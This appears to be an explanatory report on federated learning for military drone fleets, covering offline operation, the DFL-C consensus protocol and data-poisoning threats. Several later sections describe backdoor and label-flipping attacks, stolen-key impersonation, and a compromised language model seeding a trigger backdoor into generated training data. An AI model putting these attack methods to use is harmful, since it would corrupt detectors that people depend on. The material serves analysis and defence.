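Scaleout described its test with the Swedish Air Force in a company post of 30 June 2026, which Tom's Hardware summarises. The network had two ground nodes, managed by software in the cloud. ALPHA was at the air base and had a stable link. BRAVO was in a laboratory in Uppsala, and Scaleout degraded its connection, then cut it.

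While offline, BRAVO kept running its model at the full frame rate and stored its detections locally. It also continued "active learning", a term Hellander uses in his TechRadar interview to mean picking out frames for a person to label. BRAVO therefore kept gathering training material, but nothing in the account indicates that it trained on that material while offline.

When the link returned, BRAVO sent its backlog in a fixed order:

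1. a heartbeat, the short signal that a machine is alive;
2. critical alerts;
3. drift reports, which normally warn that incoming data no longer resemble what the model was trained on;
4. model updates;
5. telemetry, the routine record of how the machine has been running.

This order makes sense for an operator, who needs to know about a threat before a change in weights. But if the link returns for only a few minutes at a time, the alerts may get through while the model update is postponed repeatedly. The node would then keep reporting detections but fall further behind in contributing to the shared model.

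The account is the developer's own, and Tom's Hardware adds no independent measurements. It gives neither the length of the outage nor the model's accuracy before and after. Scaleout also disconnected the laboratory machine and left the one at the air base connected. The test is decent evidence that the software tolerates a lost link, but it doesn't show how well a shared model incorporates a late update.

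In the same interview, Hellander says that a disconnected node keeps its last approved model, and that the system can have several aggregators. If one fails, its clients can move to another and training can continue with the clients that are still reachable. That works well when an aggregator is destroyed, but if two working aggregators can't reach each other, each can keep making new versions for its own clients, leaving the fleet with two shared models. The command posts that acted as aggregators in FEDAIR may have faced this problem, but Oracle doesn't explain how the project reconciled their models.

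### Training with neighbours only

In peer training, vehicles average their weights with their neighbours' instead of relying on an aggregator. DAIS's *Federated Learning in a Resource Constrained Networked Environment*, a summary of a military research demonstration, argues for spreading the work across devices because in the field there may never be one device with enough computing power, or one that stays connected for long enough.

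When vehicles can reach only their neighbours, information travels slowly and weakens on the way. Suppose five vehicles, A to E, are in a line. Vehicle A learns something that raises one weight in its model by 1.00, and the others haven't changed. Every vehicle then averages that weight equally with its neighbours. After four exchanges, A's weight is still up by 0.31 and E's has risen by 0.02. With enough exchanges and no new training, all five would settle on the same value. But each vehicle also trains between exchanges on what it sees around it, so the models diverge again.

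In *Federated Foundation Models in Harsh Wireless Environments*, Chen, Hosseinalipour and colleagues (2025) consider large pre-trained models in mines, under water and in orbit. They warn that peer-to-peer training may converge much less well when links are sparse, and that models adapting without coordination overfit to their own surroundings. As a compromise, they suggest a hierarchy in which clients report to a nearby aggregator, which reports to a higher one. A battalion with a command post already has a similar structure.

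When vehicles work together, differences between their models are a safety problem. Suppose one drone classifies a vehicle as an armoured carrier and hands it over to a second drone, which classifies it as an ambulance. Somebody has to decide which classification to accept, possibly within seconds, and neither model's test results help much if both models have changed since testing. The second drone may also fail to find the object it was sent to follow, which is worse in a way.

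Some disagreement between models can be useful, because identical models make the same errors, but only if the operator knows that the models differ and roughly where each one is weak. The operator knows this when a fleet deliberately runs two tested models, but not when its models have drifted apart. In that case, the operator may mistake disagreement for a sensor fault or agreement for independent confirmation.

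Peer training also gives a dishonest participant more ways to interfere. A Byzantine node, which may behave in any way, including lying, can equivocate by sending different updates to two neighbours. Neither neighbour notices, because each vehicle sees only what it receives. A share of hostile vehicles that seems safe across the fleet can also be unsafe locally. If three vehicles in ten are hostile and an honest vehicle can reach only five others, three of those five may be hostile.

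### DFL-C: agreeing on the updates first

*Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (Li, Bhujel and colleagues, August 2026) proposes DFL-C, a system for keeping one common model without an aggregator. The US Office of Naval Research funded part of the work. The main idea is that if all the honest nodes start from the same model, agree on exactly the same set of updates, and combine them by the same rule, they must arrive at the same new model.

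A round goes as follows:

1. Every node trains the current common model on its own labelled data.
2. It sends its update to all the others. Each receiver repeats to everyone what it received. A node accepts an update only after enough others have repeated the identical one, so if the sender gave out several different updates, none of them gathers enough support.
3. The nodes vote on which of the accepted updates belong in the common set.
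4. Each node calculates the same trust score for every participant, and uses the scores as weights when it adds the updates to the model.

The guarantee depends on the condition

$$N \ge 3F + 1$$

where $N$ is the number of nodes and $F$ the number that may be Byzantine. The nodes can't wait for all $N$, because $F$ of them might stay silent for ever, so they proceed once $N - F$ have responded. With ten nodes of which three may be hostile, that is seven. Any two groups of seven drawn from ten have at least four members in common, and at most three of those are hostile. At least one honest node therefore belongs to both groups, and since an honest node supports only one version of an update, two conflicting versions can't both pass. The condition also keeps the hostile updates in a minority, at no more than three in seven.

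The trust score deals with a different danger, a node that sends everyone the same harmful update. For each update in the common set, DFL-C measures $C$, how close it lies to the most similar updates from other nodes, and $T$, how steady that node's updates have been over recent rounds. With equal emphasis on each, the score for the round is

$$q = \sqrt{C \times T}$$

The node's running score is then 80% of its old score plus 20% of its share of the round's total. If a node is caught equivocating, its score drops to zero. Any other node whose update isn't in the common set keeps 80% of its score.

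That last rule brings participation bias back. A vehicle keeps about half its influence after missing three rounds and about a tenth after missing ten. The other two measures could also penalise honest vehicles in a varied fleet. The only drone over snow will send updates unlike the others', and a drone that moves from forest to desert will send updates unlike its earlier ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge the second problem and leave abrupt changes of surroundings to future work.

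### How it compares with BALANCE

Li and colleagues tested DFL-C on small standard image sets against BALANCE, a method in which each node averages its own model with those of neighbours that pass a trust check. BALANCE isn't designed to produce a common model, so its nodes end up with different accuracies. The table gives results for ten nodes training LeNet-5, a very small network. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. In the label-flipping attack, hostile nodes train on wrong labels to lower the model's accuracy.

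| Data | DFL-C, no attack | BALANCE, no attack | DFL-C, attack | BALANCE, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, even | 89 | 86 (81–89) | 89 | 82 (75–87) |
| Fashion-MNIST, α = 0.3 | 69 | 63 (47–74) | 68 | 55 (35–69) |
| CIFAR-10, even | 57 | 55 (49–58) | 56 | 51 (43–56) |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.3 | 48 | 43 (29–51) | 46 | 36 (19–48) |

The figures are percentages of correct answers, rounded, with BALANCE's worst and best nodes in brackets.

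The range between the best and worst nodes matters more here than the average. With uneven clothing data and an attack, BALANCE's best node was right 69% of the time and its worst 35%, while every honest DFL-C node had the same model at 68%. Without an attack, BALANCE's best node reached 74%, five points above DFL-C. The shared model was therefore slightly less accurate than BALANCE's best node but much more accurate than its worst, which makes it a good choice for a fleet whose commander can't tell in advance which vehicles would end up with the best or worst models.

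Li and colleagues also ran DFL-C's agreement procedure without the trust scores. Under equivocation, this version stayed close to a centrally coordinated model, so the agreement procedure seems to provide the protection against equivocation. Under label flipping, it did clearly worse than the full system, which is evidence that the scores help too. They also tested a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen pattern in the image. DFL-C and BALANCE both kept the attack success rate near zero, but the version without trust scores acquired the backdoor in the first round.

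The comparison favours DFL-C somewhat. Its nodes use updates from the whole network, while each BALANCE node received updates from only five neighbours, so some of the difference comes from having more information. Li and colleagues also wrote the BALANCE program they tested. None of the attackers adapted to the trust scores, for example by behaving well for many rounds before attacking, and Li and colleagues leave such attacks to later work.

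The networks had 4 to 13 nodes, and message traffic grows quickly as nodes are added because every node sends messages to every other node. On Raspberry Pi 4 computers, a training round with ResNet-18, a larger model, took one to four hours. Agreement on models of that kind took seconds to tens of seconds, which is negligible by comparison. On machines with graphics processors, a training session took only 3 to 10 seconds, so agreement on a larger model could take longer than training.

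A radio link would probably be slower than the laboratory network. In a fleet of ten, each node has to receive at least nine updates per round. If each update is 6.7 megabytes, the size of the larger digit-recognition network in the original FedAvg experiments, receiving them takes about eight minutes at one megabit per second, not counting the repeated messages. If the vehicles train only a head of 12,810 weights, it takes under four seconds. This kind of agreement may therefore be practical only if the vehicles freeze a good pre-trained backbone.

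### When the fleet splits in two

DFL-C assumes that every message eventually arrives, however long it takes. Li and colleagues didn't test a cut link, but its effect can be calculated. In a fleet of ten designed to tolerate up to three hostile vehicles, a new version of the model needs responses from seven. If jamming splits the fleet seven to three, the larger group can continue only if all seven respond. The three absent vehicles, though honest, use up the whole allowance for faults, so one more failure stops the training. If the split is five and five, neither group has seven, so there is no new shared version until the link returns.

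Permanently losing vehicles has the same effect. If four of the ten are shot down, the remaining six can never reach seven unless someone with authority redefines the fleet as smaller.

A lower threshold doesn't solve this. If five vehicles were enough to make a new common version, both halves could make one, and the two versions would differ. Any rule that guarantees a single version must prevent at least one side of a split from making a new one.

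Giving one command post the sole right to issue versions avoids the deadlock, because the half of the fleet that can reach the post keeps training while the other half waits. However, an enemy can stop the learning by destroying the post, and a compromised post can corrupt the model on every vehicle. Li and colleagues designed DFL-C for nodes with no prior hierarchy of trust. Within one army such a hierarchy usually exists, so a designated post with a deputy is probably simpler. DFL-C makes more sense between allies, none of whom wants another's server to control what its drones recognise.

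The mission can continue when learning stops, because every vehicle still has the last common version of the model. How much harm the pause does depends on how fast conditions change. In Baxter's experiment with Raspberry Pi computers, 75 federated rounds improved a pre-trained model by 3.14%. At one to four hours a round, 75 rounds would take between three and twelve and a half days. By this very rough comparison, a pause of several days does little harm while the surroundings stay the same. If the enemy starts using a new kind of camouflage on the first day, the same pause could do much more.

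Letting each half continue training keeps the models current but produces two of them. The longer each half trains alone on its own kind of data, the worse averaging is likely to work when they reconnect. The staleness discount wouldn't correct for this, because it counts versions of the shared model, not how long a client has trained alone.

For most outages, it is better for both sides to keep collecting and labelling pictures while flying the last model version they shared. When the link returns, the ground nodes can train on the stored pictures in several short rounds instead of merging two models that have diverged. This requires storage and more link time than a single exchange, but vehicles over the same area never run different versions of the model.

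The case for a local version of the model is stronger when a unit has been cut off for weeks and faces a vehicle that its model keeps failing to detect. Running the same version matters most for vehicles that look at the same objects or hand targets to one another. Two units forty kilometres apart can run different versions with little harm, as long as every vehicle within each unit runs the same one and nobody passes a target between the units on the assumption that their models agree.

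## How can a poisoned update reach a fleet?

A vehicle that reconnects after two days out of contact may send an update that is hostile as well as old. An enemy can interfere at five points: the scene in front of the camera, the labels, the vehicle, the radio link and the aggregator. The usual protection is authentication, in which each machine signs what it sends with a secret key. A valid signature shows that the sender had the key and that nobody altered the message on the way. It does not verify the images used to train the update, so a correctly signed update can still be based on bad data.

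### Staged scenes and wrong labels

An enemy can change what a drone learns without touching a computer, by changing what the drone films. Armies have long built dummy tanks to fool human observers, and footage of dummies can mislead a model in two ways. If the person labelling the frames mistakes the dummies for tanks, the model learns to report dummies as tanks. Even if the labels are correct, the model may learn to recognise dummies by an incidental feature of those pictures, such as the netting over them. It may then miss real tanks under similar netting.

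*Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a survey by Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026), describes data poisoning as the work of an attacker who can modify the clients' training data. An enemy using a decoy doesn't need that access. He needs only a place that drones film often, though he can't choose which frames a ground node trains on. This point about decoys is inferred from how training works, not from an experiment.

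Selection software like Scaleout's may increase the share of training frames that show an attacker's dummy, because it is likely to pick frames with a strange-looking dummy for a person to label. Suppose an hour of video has 108,000 frames and the dummy appears in 1,080 of them, or 1%. If the software selects 300 frames for labelling and 60 show the dummy, its share has risen to 20%. Several uncompromised drones may also film the same dummy and produce similar bad updates, so a defence that looks for outliers would miss them.

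Authentication does not stop any of this, because the drone, the camera and the key are all genuine. A Virginia Tech project on military networks with sporadic links seeks ways for a node to also prove cryptographically that its data comply with a security policy. Such a policy could require footage to come from a known camera at a known time and place, but footage of a dummy would still pass.

To attack the labels directly, an enemy needs help from the person who assigns them or access to the files that hold them. Logins keep outsiders out and record who labelled what, which may deter an insider, but they don't detect wrong labels. Raj and colleagues describe an attack that swaps labels between the classes whose features lie closest together. A tired labeller probably confuses the same classes, so the swapped labels would be hard to distinguish from honest mistakes.

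Correct labels don't rule out poisoning. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker keeps the labels correct and changes the images in ways people don't notice. According to the same survey, such attacks are unfeasible with non-IID data, which would be one advantage of a fleet whose drones see very different places.

### Captured and compromised vehicles

The danger from a captured drone depends on where training happens. If a ground node does the training, an enemy who controls the drone may be able to send the node false footage, but a person still labels the frames and the node still calculates the update. If the drone trains on board, the enemy can alter its data or write its update directly.

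In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) treat the difference between altering a device's training data and breaking into the device as important. An attacker who can only alter data is limited to updates that real training could produce, while one who has broken into the device can send any update. They expect the second kind of attacker to control fewer clients because breaking into phones is expensive. Physical access to a captured drone removes some of that difficulty for an enemy, if the drone's owner hasn't yet cancelled its key.

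An enemy can use malware to send poisoned updates from a drone that keeps flying for its owner, so no missing aircraft alerts the owner to the attack. *XFED* (2026) studies compromised clients that each produce a harmful update using only what is on their own device, without communicating with one another. The lack of communication makes the attack harder to design but suits it to a battlefield where jamming might prevent compromised drones from coordinating.

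Authentication keeps out attackers who have no key, but not those who have stolen one. Sabo, Alkharsh and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning*, using Raspberry Pi and Nvidia Jetson boards in place of drones on a bench at Newcastle University. The researchers encrypted the connections and had each client sign a timestamp with its own key. They then gave their attacker a copy of one client's key, as if from a crashed drone. The attacker forced the real client offline and connected in its place, and the server accepted the connection. An enemy with a stolen key therefore needs only a radio within range, not a flyable copy of the drone, though how easily he can get the key depends on how the drone stores it.

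### The link and the aggregator

An attacker between two machines can read or change the traffic on an unprotected link. *Federated Lightweight Intrusion Detection in Drone Swarms with Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes this risk for drones and ground stations. As long as the keys are safe, encryption prevents the attacker from reading the traffic, and signatures expose any changes. Neither prevents jamming, and an enemy who chooses which drones to jam influences what the model learns.

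Sabo and colleagues measured the effect of lost clients by forcing some off a Wi-Fi network during training. Ten Raspberry Pi clients and, separately, seven Jetson clients trained on CIFAR-10 for ten rounds. The attack targeted 20% of the Raspberry Pis in round 5 and grew to 80% in round 8. The attack on the Jetsons lasted from round 5 to round 7 and reached 60% of them.

| Boards | Even data, no attack | Even data, attack | Uneven data, no attack | Uneven data, attack |
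|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi | 57.0 | 49.8 | 55.4 | 39.6 |
| Jetson | 73.4 | 71.1 | 76.3 | 68.4 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers after round 10. In a further test on the Raspberry Pis, the team removed the two clients with the most examples of two particular classes. Together these clients held about 31% of the training data, and final accuracy fell by 3.61 points. An enemy could keep the fleet from learning about his new vehicles, without forging anything, by jamming the only drone filming them.

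The researchers acknowledge that their attack depended on the Wi-Fi network running without the standard protection against forged disconnection messages. A military radio would require a different attack, though ordinary jamming would have a similar effect. The runs were also short, which left little time to recover. A fleet that starts from a good pre-trained model should lose less, because it has less to gain from each round.

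An enemy who controls the aggregator can rewrite the shared model directly, without poisoning an update. Signatures don't prevent this, because the bad model comes from the machine the vehicles are set up to accept models from. Someone independent of the aggregator has to test the model before its release. Placing aggregators in command posts near the front, as FEDAIR did, makes them easier for an enemy to reach. Peer training has no aggregator to capture, but it lets a hostile node send conflicting updates to different peers. A tampered pre-trained checkpoint would compromise the model before federated training began.

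### Attacks and broken cameras

An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy, while a targeted attack, such as a backdoor, changes one behaviour and leaves the rest unchanged. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to targeted attacks. If 20 images in a test set of 5,000 show a particular air-defence vehicle, a model that misses all 20 loses at most 0.4 percentage points. DAIS's *Model Poisoning Attacks and Defences in Federated Learning*, a summary of coalition research by IBM, the US Army Research Laboratory and Princeton, reports that an attacker could alter weights to cause a chosen misclassification while staying inconspicuous.

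An untargeted attack should be easier to notice, but Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an operator often doesn't reliably know how accurate the model should be. An operator who believes 80% is the best achievable accuracy won't look for an attack that lowered it from 85%. Drones that move from forest to snow may also lose five points without any attack.

Accidental faults complicate this further. *Towards Reliable Participation in UAV-Enabled Federated Edge Learning on Non-IID Data* (Cheriguene, Jaafar and colleagues, 2023) sorts unreliable drones into adversaries, stragglers that respond slowly, and dropouts that leave a round early, for example because of a lost link or an empty battery. A drone that trains on bad images because its camera lens is cracked fits none of these groups, since it responds on time and nobody has tampered with it.

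According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, a detector can't distinguish an untargeted attack from a system failure that corrupts updates. The aggregator should leave out a harmful update whatever its cause, but the cause determines what operators do next. They would replace a cracked lens, but for a hostile drone they would need to cancel its key and check every version of the shared model it contributed to. Looking at the footage will often reveal the cause, and this is easier in ground training because the ground node already has the footage.

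### One vehicle in ten

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that poisoning is a much weaker threat to working systems than the research suggests. Earlier studies often assumed that the attacker controlled up to a quarter of the clients. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so a quarter would be 250 million phones. They put the realistic limits at 0.1% of clients for an attacker who alters data and 0.01% for one who alters updates.

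One hostile vehicle in a fleet of ten is 10% of the clients, which is 100 times the first limit (0.1%) and 1,000 times the second (0.01%). A fleet would need 10,000 clients for one captured vehicle to make up only 0.01% of them.

Within those limits, and with plain averaging, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.6% to 85.1% when the attacker altered data and to 82.9% when the attacker altered updates. On handwritten characters, altering updates lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4%, a serious loss from one compromised client in 10,000. The claim that poisoning is weak therefore depends partly on defences. With robust aggregation, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings, even with 1% of clients compromised.

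Random sampling also protects phones, because each round uses only a small share of them. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider a system that picks 10 of its 100 clients per round. They calculate that an attacker must control 71 clients to have a 99% chance of getting at least four of them into a given round. In a fleet of ten vehicles that all take part in every round, an attacker needs to control only four to have four in each round.

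Other assumptions in *Back to the Drawing Board* hold better. It assumes that the operator can keep out fake accounts. An armed force should be good at that, because it knows each vehicle by serial number and can inspect it, which Google can't do with a phone. For groups of up to 100 clients, the paper assumes that the clients are professionally run organisations bound by contract, such as banks and hospitals. It reports that altered data was completely ineffective in such groups, even against plain averaging, and treats altered updates as unlikely. Ground nodes at guarded bases resemble those organisations, but drones over enemy territory don't. Altered data can also do real harm in a small group, as wrong labels on hostile nodes did to BALANCE in Li and colleagues' tests with only ten nodes.

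The paper also assumes that the model in training differs from the one in use, so an attacker learns nothing about the model in training by querying the one in use. This assumption fails if a fleet flies the latest shared version, because a captured drone then contains it. The experiments cover only untargeted attacks, but an enemy might well prefer a targeted attack that makes the model miss one type of vehicle.

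The paper also argues that someone who controls millions of phones can make more money by stealing passwords than by poisoning a model. Similarly, an enemy who captures a drone can study its model at leisure and look for camouflage that defeats it, without sending any updates. That may be easier than poisoning, and authentication does nothing to prevent it.

The reassuring conclusion holds fairly well for guarded ground nodes, at least against untargeted attacks, but it hardly applies to a small fleet that trains on board.

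### Replies from 2025 and 2026

In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2025), Xie, Fang and Gong concede that existing attacks work less well against systems with defences. They attribute this to harmful updates cancelling one another out over successive rounds, and their own attack aims to keep the updates consistent. But the experiment that motivates their method assumes fake clients equal to 20% of the number of genuine ones. For ten drones, an attacker would have to enrol two impostors, and enrolment is where military authentication should be strongest. *XFED* also objects that fake clients have to get past verification, and describes malware on genuine devices as more realistic.

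Chen, Zhao and colleagues come closest to settling the dispute, though their paper is a preprint and reports results only for backdoors. They tested six attacks on systems of 100 clients, with 1% to 10% of them compromised, random client selection, uneven data and unreliable links. The aggregator used plain averaging with no defence. Several attacks still succeeded often on CIFAR-10 and two text datasets. Others became erratic, and compromising more clients didn't reliably strengthen them. One attack on a dataset of shopping records reached a high success rate only at a setting where normal accuracy collapsed, which an operator would notice.

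These results may understate the danger to a small fleet. The upper end of the range, 10%, matches one drone in ten, but each compromised client was randomly selected for only about one round in ten. A hostile drone in a small fleet could take part in every round. The same paper lists 14 federated learning platforms and simulators, 11 of which have no built-in defence against poisoning.

### The AERPAW experiments

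Kostage, Adepu and colleagues (2025) report the experiments closest to a poisoned drone fleet in *Federated Learning-enabled Network Incident Anomaly Detection Optimization for Drone Swarms*. They used AERPAW, a US research platform with drones, radio towers and computers. AERPAW has an emulator that imitates the drones and their radio links in software, and a physical testbed that runs the same programs on real equipment (*Autonomous Agricultural Monitoring with Aerial Drones and RF Energy-Harvesting Sensor Tags*, 2025).

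The study by Kostage and colleagues is better evidence about software than about flight, because the flights appear to have been emulated. The researchers present the work as a test on drones in flight, but they also write of "emulated scenarios" and "simulated flight paths". Their measurements also suggest emulation. Energy use was 7% in every run with moving drones, however hard the processors worked, which the researchers attribute to the emulator. The average data rate without an attack was 8.65 gigabits a second, far more than a small drone's radio would normally carry.

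The setup had two to five drone nodes, one of them malicious, and a fixed node that averaged their updates. The poisoned model is a small network that sorts computer traffic into normal and suspicious, and doesn't recognise objects in images. It was trained on two public datasets, CICIOT and IoTBotNet. The attacker either flipped labels or added noise to the input values, at poisoning volumes of 33% and 66%.

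The team tried two defences. Differential privacy limits the size of each training step and adds random noise to it. Adversarial training includes deliberately distorted examples so that the model learns to resist them. The table shows accuracy after three rounds under the noise attack.

| Defence | CICIOT, 33% | CICIOT, 66% | IoTBotNet, 33% | IoTBotNet, 66% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | 76.5 | 72.5 | 81.1 | 26.4 |
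| Adversarial training | 85.8 | 81.9 | 83.7 | 80.3 |
| Both | 91.1 | 71.6 | 79.5 | 67.7 |

Without an attack or a defence, accuracy was 93.2% on CICIOT and 91.2% on IoTBotNet. The abstract attributes the 91.1% to adversarial training, but the results section reports that figure for the two defences combined. Adversarial training alone gave steadier results and did best against flipped labels.

The researchers report no run of the noise attack without a defence, so nobody can tell how much harm the attack did or how much of it a defence repaired. Some of the lost accuracy may come from the defences themselves, since differential privacy adds noise and the researchers also removed a layer from the CICIOT network when they used differential privacy.

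The overhead is clearer. According to the abstract, the defences increased processor use "by up to 233%", but 233% is the peak reading, on a scale where 100% normally means one fully used processor core. The peak was 207% with neither attack nor defence, so the increase was about an eighth. The increase in running time, from 204 seconds to 857, is a more serious problem.

The team also trained a YOLOv8 object detector by federated learning, without poisoning it. Even on AERPAW's computers, training took about 2.8 hours, while the flights lasted only 25 to 60 minutes. This is another reason to train detectors on the ground.

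### Has it happened?

Researchers carried out all the attacks in these studies on their own systems, and none is a confirmed case of an enemy poisoning a military model. DAIS puts its own demonstration at readiness level 3, a laboratory proof of concept on the usual nine-step scale. In its call for solutions, IEEE AESS tells entrants to plan for "adversarial endpoints", so engineers take the threat seriously, but that isn't evidence of an attack.

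The lack of a confirmed case of poisoning is weak evidence that none has occurred. An armed force that found a poisoned model would have good reason to keep it secret, and a failure caused by a backdoor might look like an ordinary missed target. There may also have been little to attack, since the public record shows federated training in trials and exercises but not in combat.

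## Is a pre-trained model harder or easier to poison?

Pre-training can make a fleet's model harder to poison through one vehicle's updates, but it also gives an attacker the option of poisoning the pre-trained checkpoint. If the vehicles train only a small head on a fixed backbone, a hostile vehicle can change only a small part of the model. However, all the vehicles start from the same checkpoint, so a fault in it reaches the whole fleet before any vehicle sends an update. The evidence comes from laboratory experiments on drawings, photographs, text and robots, and much of it concerns models far larger than a small drone can run.

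### What a frozen backbone prevents

The head gives each class a score by multiplying the image's features by that class's weights and adding a constant. Suppose an attacker wants the model to report a tank as a truck whenever the tank has a white square on its turret. The square changes the features from $h$ to $h + d$. The answer then switches only if

$$(w_{\text{truck}} - w_{\text{tank}})\cdot d \;>\; z_{\text{tank}} - z_{\text{truck}}$$

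where $w$ stands for a class's weights and the right-hand side is the tank's lead in the scores without the square. A poisoned update to the head can change $w$. It can't change $d$, because the frozen backbone determines how strongly the features respond to the square. If $d$ is close to zero, the attacker would need enormous weights. If the clients also train the backbone, he can teach it to respond strongly to his square.

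Perifanis and Pavlidis make the same argument about their doodle experiment, in which clients trained only the head. They consider this harder to attack than training from scratch, where the network could learn a dedicated detector for the trigger. The reasoning is sound, but they did not run the attack on a trainable backbone, so their results don't show how much freezing the backbone helps.

A public checkpoint weakens this protection. An attacker can test thousands of patterns on his own computer and keep the one that moves the features furthest towards the class he wants. He can also measure which classes have the most similar features to choose which labels to swap. Freezing the backbone makes this preparation more reliable because the fleet will still be using the features he measured. If the fleet first fine-tunes the backbone on its own secret images, the public copy is less useful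 to him until he captures a drone. Raj and colleagues list participants and end users among the possible adversaries, since both have access to the shared model.

Training adapters offers less protection than training the head alone, because an adapter usually sits inside the backbone and changes the features that pass through it. An attacker who trains an adapter can therefore change $d$ as well.

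### The attacks on the doodle classifier

Perifanis and Pavlidis attacked the ten simulated clients from their clean run, with plain FedAvg and no defence. Malicious clients altered their training data but otherwise followed the rules. For the backdoor, each one added a white 32-pixel mark to the corner of 20% of its drawings, none of them donuts, and relabelled those drawings as donuts. In a separate label-flipping attack, each one relabelled all its circles as donuts.

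| Malicious clients | Drawings with the mark | Backdoor success | Accuracy under backdoor | Circles relabelled | Circles taken for donuts | Accuracy under flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.4 | 97.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 97.6 |
| 1 of 10 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 97.6 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 97.6 |
| 3 of 10 | 6.8 | 21.9 | 97.3 | 64.3 | 12.6 | 96.5 |
| 5 of 10 | 10.0 | 31.3 | 97.1 | 21.4 | 0.6 | 97.7 |
| All 10 | 20.0 | 54.7 | 96.8 | 100 | 97.8 | 87.9 |

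All figures are percentages after 50 rounds. The second and fifth columns give shares of the clients' combined training data.

The backdoor lowered accuracy on clean drawings by at most 0.8 points, probably too little for an operator to notice. With one malicious client in ten, the case closest to a single captured drone, the attack had almost no effect. Even when every client was malicious, the mark worked only about half the time, which fits the idea that a frozen backbone hinders the attacker.

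This is only partly reassuring. The backdoor's success rate was still rising when training stopped. With five malicious clients, it rose from 27.3% to 31.3% in the last ten rounds, and a fleet in service might train for far more than 50 rounds. The attackers did not enlarge their updates or choose a mark to suit the backbone. Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each configuration only once, so small differences between the rows may be chance.

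Label flipping did harm with three malicious clients but none with five. The researchers picked the malicious clients at random for each run, and the uneven data split had given some clients far more circles than others. The three clients held 888 of the 1,381 circles (64.3%), while the five held only 296 (21.4%), although they had half of all the training data.

A short calculation shows why the share of circles matters. Suppose that a share $p$ of very similar drawings carry the label "donut" and the rest carry the label "circle". If the model gives "donut" a probability of $q$, its average training error is

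$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$$

This is smallest when $q = p$, so training pushes the model towards "donut" only when more than half of the labels are wrong. Perifanis and Pavlidis say FedAvg over a frozen backbone behaves roughly like training on all the clients' data together, so the honest clients' circles count against the false ones.

At 64.3%, the attack had flipped only 12.6% of the test circles by round 50, though that share was still rising. The test circles were probably easier than the clients' deliberately difficult drawings, and 403 of the 500 had been in the central training data. When every circle carried the wrong label, more than half of the test circles had flipped by round 6, so good central training delayed the damage by only a few rounds.

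This result matters for a fleet in which only one vehicle sees a rare object. Suppose ten vehicles have 1,000 training images each, and only one has filmed a new air-defence vehicle, in 40 images. Those images are only 0.4% of the fleet's training data, but they are its only examples of that class. If they are mislabelled, no other client has correct examples to offset them. Averaging would still dilute the update from the vehicle that filmed them, so the error would probably spread more slowly than in the run where every client was malicious. But more rounds would not correct it, and the effect is the same whether an enemy mislabelled the images deliberately or a tired labeller did so by accident.

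The aggregator could reduce this risk by counting how many clients supply examples of each class and having a person check the pictures when only one client does. The clients would then have to report what they have seen, which may be secret.

### A compromised starting model

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning*, studied an attack that takes place before any client trains. It works as follows:

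1. An attacker hides instructions in a large language model that the server's operator obtains from an open source.
2. The operator asks this model for artificial training examples. Some of them contain a trigger and a false label.
3. The server trains a smaller model on the examples, and the smaller model learns the backdoor.
4. The server sends it to the clients as their starting point, and they train it on clean data.

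For film reviews, the trigger was the meaningless word "cf" at the end of a text. For images, the language model wrote prompts for an image generator, and some of the resulting pictures showed a dog with a tennis ball but were labelled "cat". A military trigger might be a particular marking or type of netting that an enemy could put on a real vehicle.

The researchers compared this attack with an ordinary one, in which a single client in 100 poisoned its own data. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded after 50 rounds, with data spread evenly among the clients.

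| Data | No attack | One malicious client in 100 | Compromised starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 22.3 | 65.8 | 99.8 |
| News topics | 1.2 | 7.5 | 93.8 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 8.1 | 6.0 | 74.4 |

The compromised starting model did far more harm than the malicious client because every client inherited its backdoor, while the malicious client was only sometimes among the 15 selected for a round. The difference disappeared in a small group of ten clients that all took part in every round, where one malicious client achieved an attack success rate of 98.5% to 100% on the two text datasets.

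That is far above the 0.7% that one malicious client in ten achieved in the doodle experiment. Freezing may explain part of the gap, since the clients in the text experiments appear to have trained the whole network. But the tasks and triggers also differed, and a word that never occurs in clean text may be much easier to learn than a mark in the corner of a drawing. The comparison still suggests that the low doodle figure is a poor guide to what one captured drone could do to a fleet that trains its whole model.

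Li, Wang and colleagues claim that their attack evades robust aggregation because every client behaves honestly and sends no unusual update. The reasoning is convincing, but they tested the attack only with plain FedAvg, not with robust aggregation. They also report that accuracy on clean data usually fell by less than one point. On photographs, however, it fell by 3.8 points with evenly distributed data and 4.4 with unevenly distributed data, which a careful tester might notice.

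In the experiment, the poison came through artificial training data rather than a tampered checkpoint file, so it is relevant to plans like Scaleout's, in which a first model learns from generated battlefield images. A fleet that starts with such a model depends on whoever controls the image generator, though nothing suggests a problem with AI Verse's images.

Later work applies the idea to other kinds of federated learning. *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2023) considers clients that share a public dataset. If a compromised model generates that dataset, the clients' models inherit the backdoor. This could affect a mixed fleet whose vehicles run different networks and so can't average their weights.

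### How long a backdoor survives

In the tests on text, the backdoor from the compromised starting model weakened only slightly over 50 rounds of training on clean data. *Foundation Models in Federated Learning* (2024) argues that federated training can even reinforce such a backdoor after the attacker has gone. In the system it describes, clients also learn from one another's models, and all of those models already carry the backdoor.

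Clean training is bad at removing backdoors because clean images don't contain the trigger. The model makes no mistakes on them that would expose the fault. This is easy to see for a head on a frozen backbone. From the gradient that Perifanis and Pavlidis derive for such a head, one plain training step changes the weights of a class $c$ by

$$\Delta w_c = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i (y_{ic} - p_{ic})\,h_i$$

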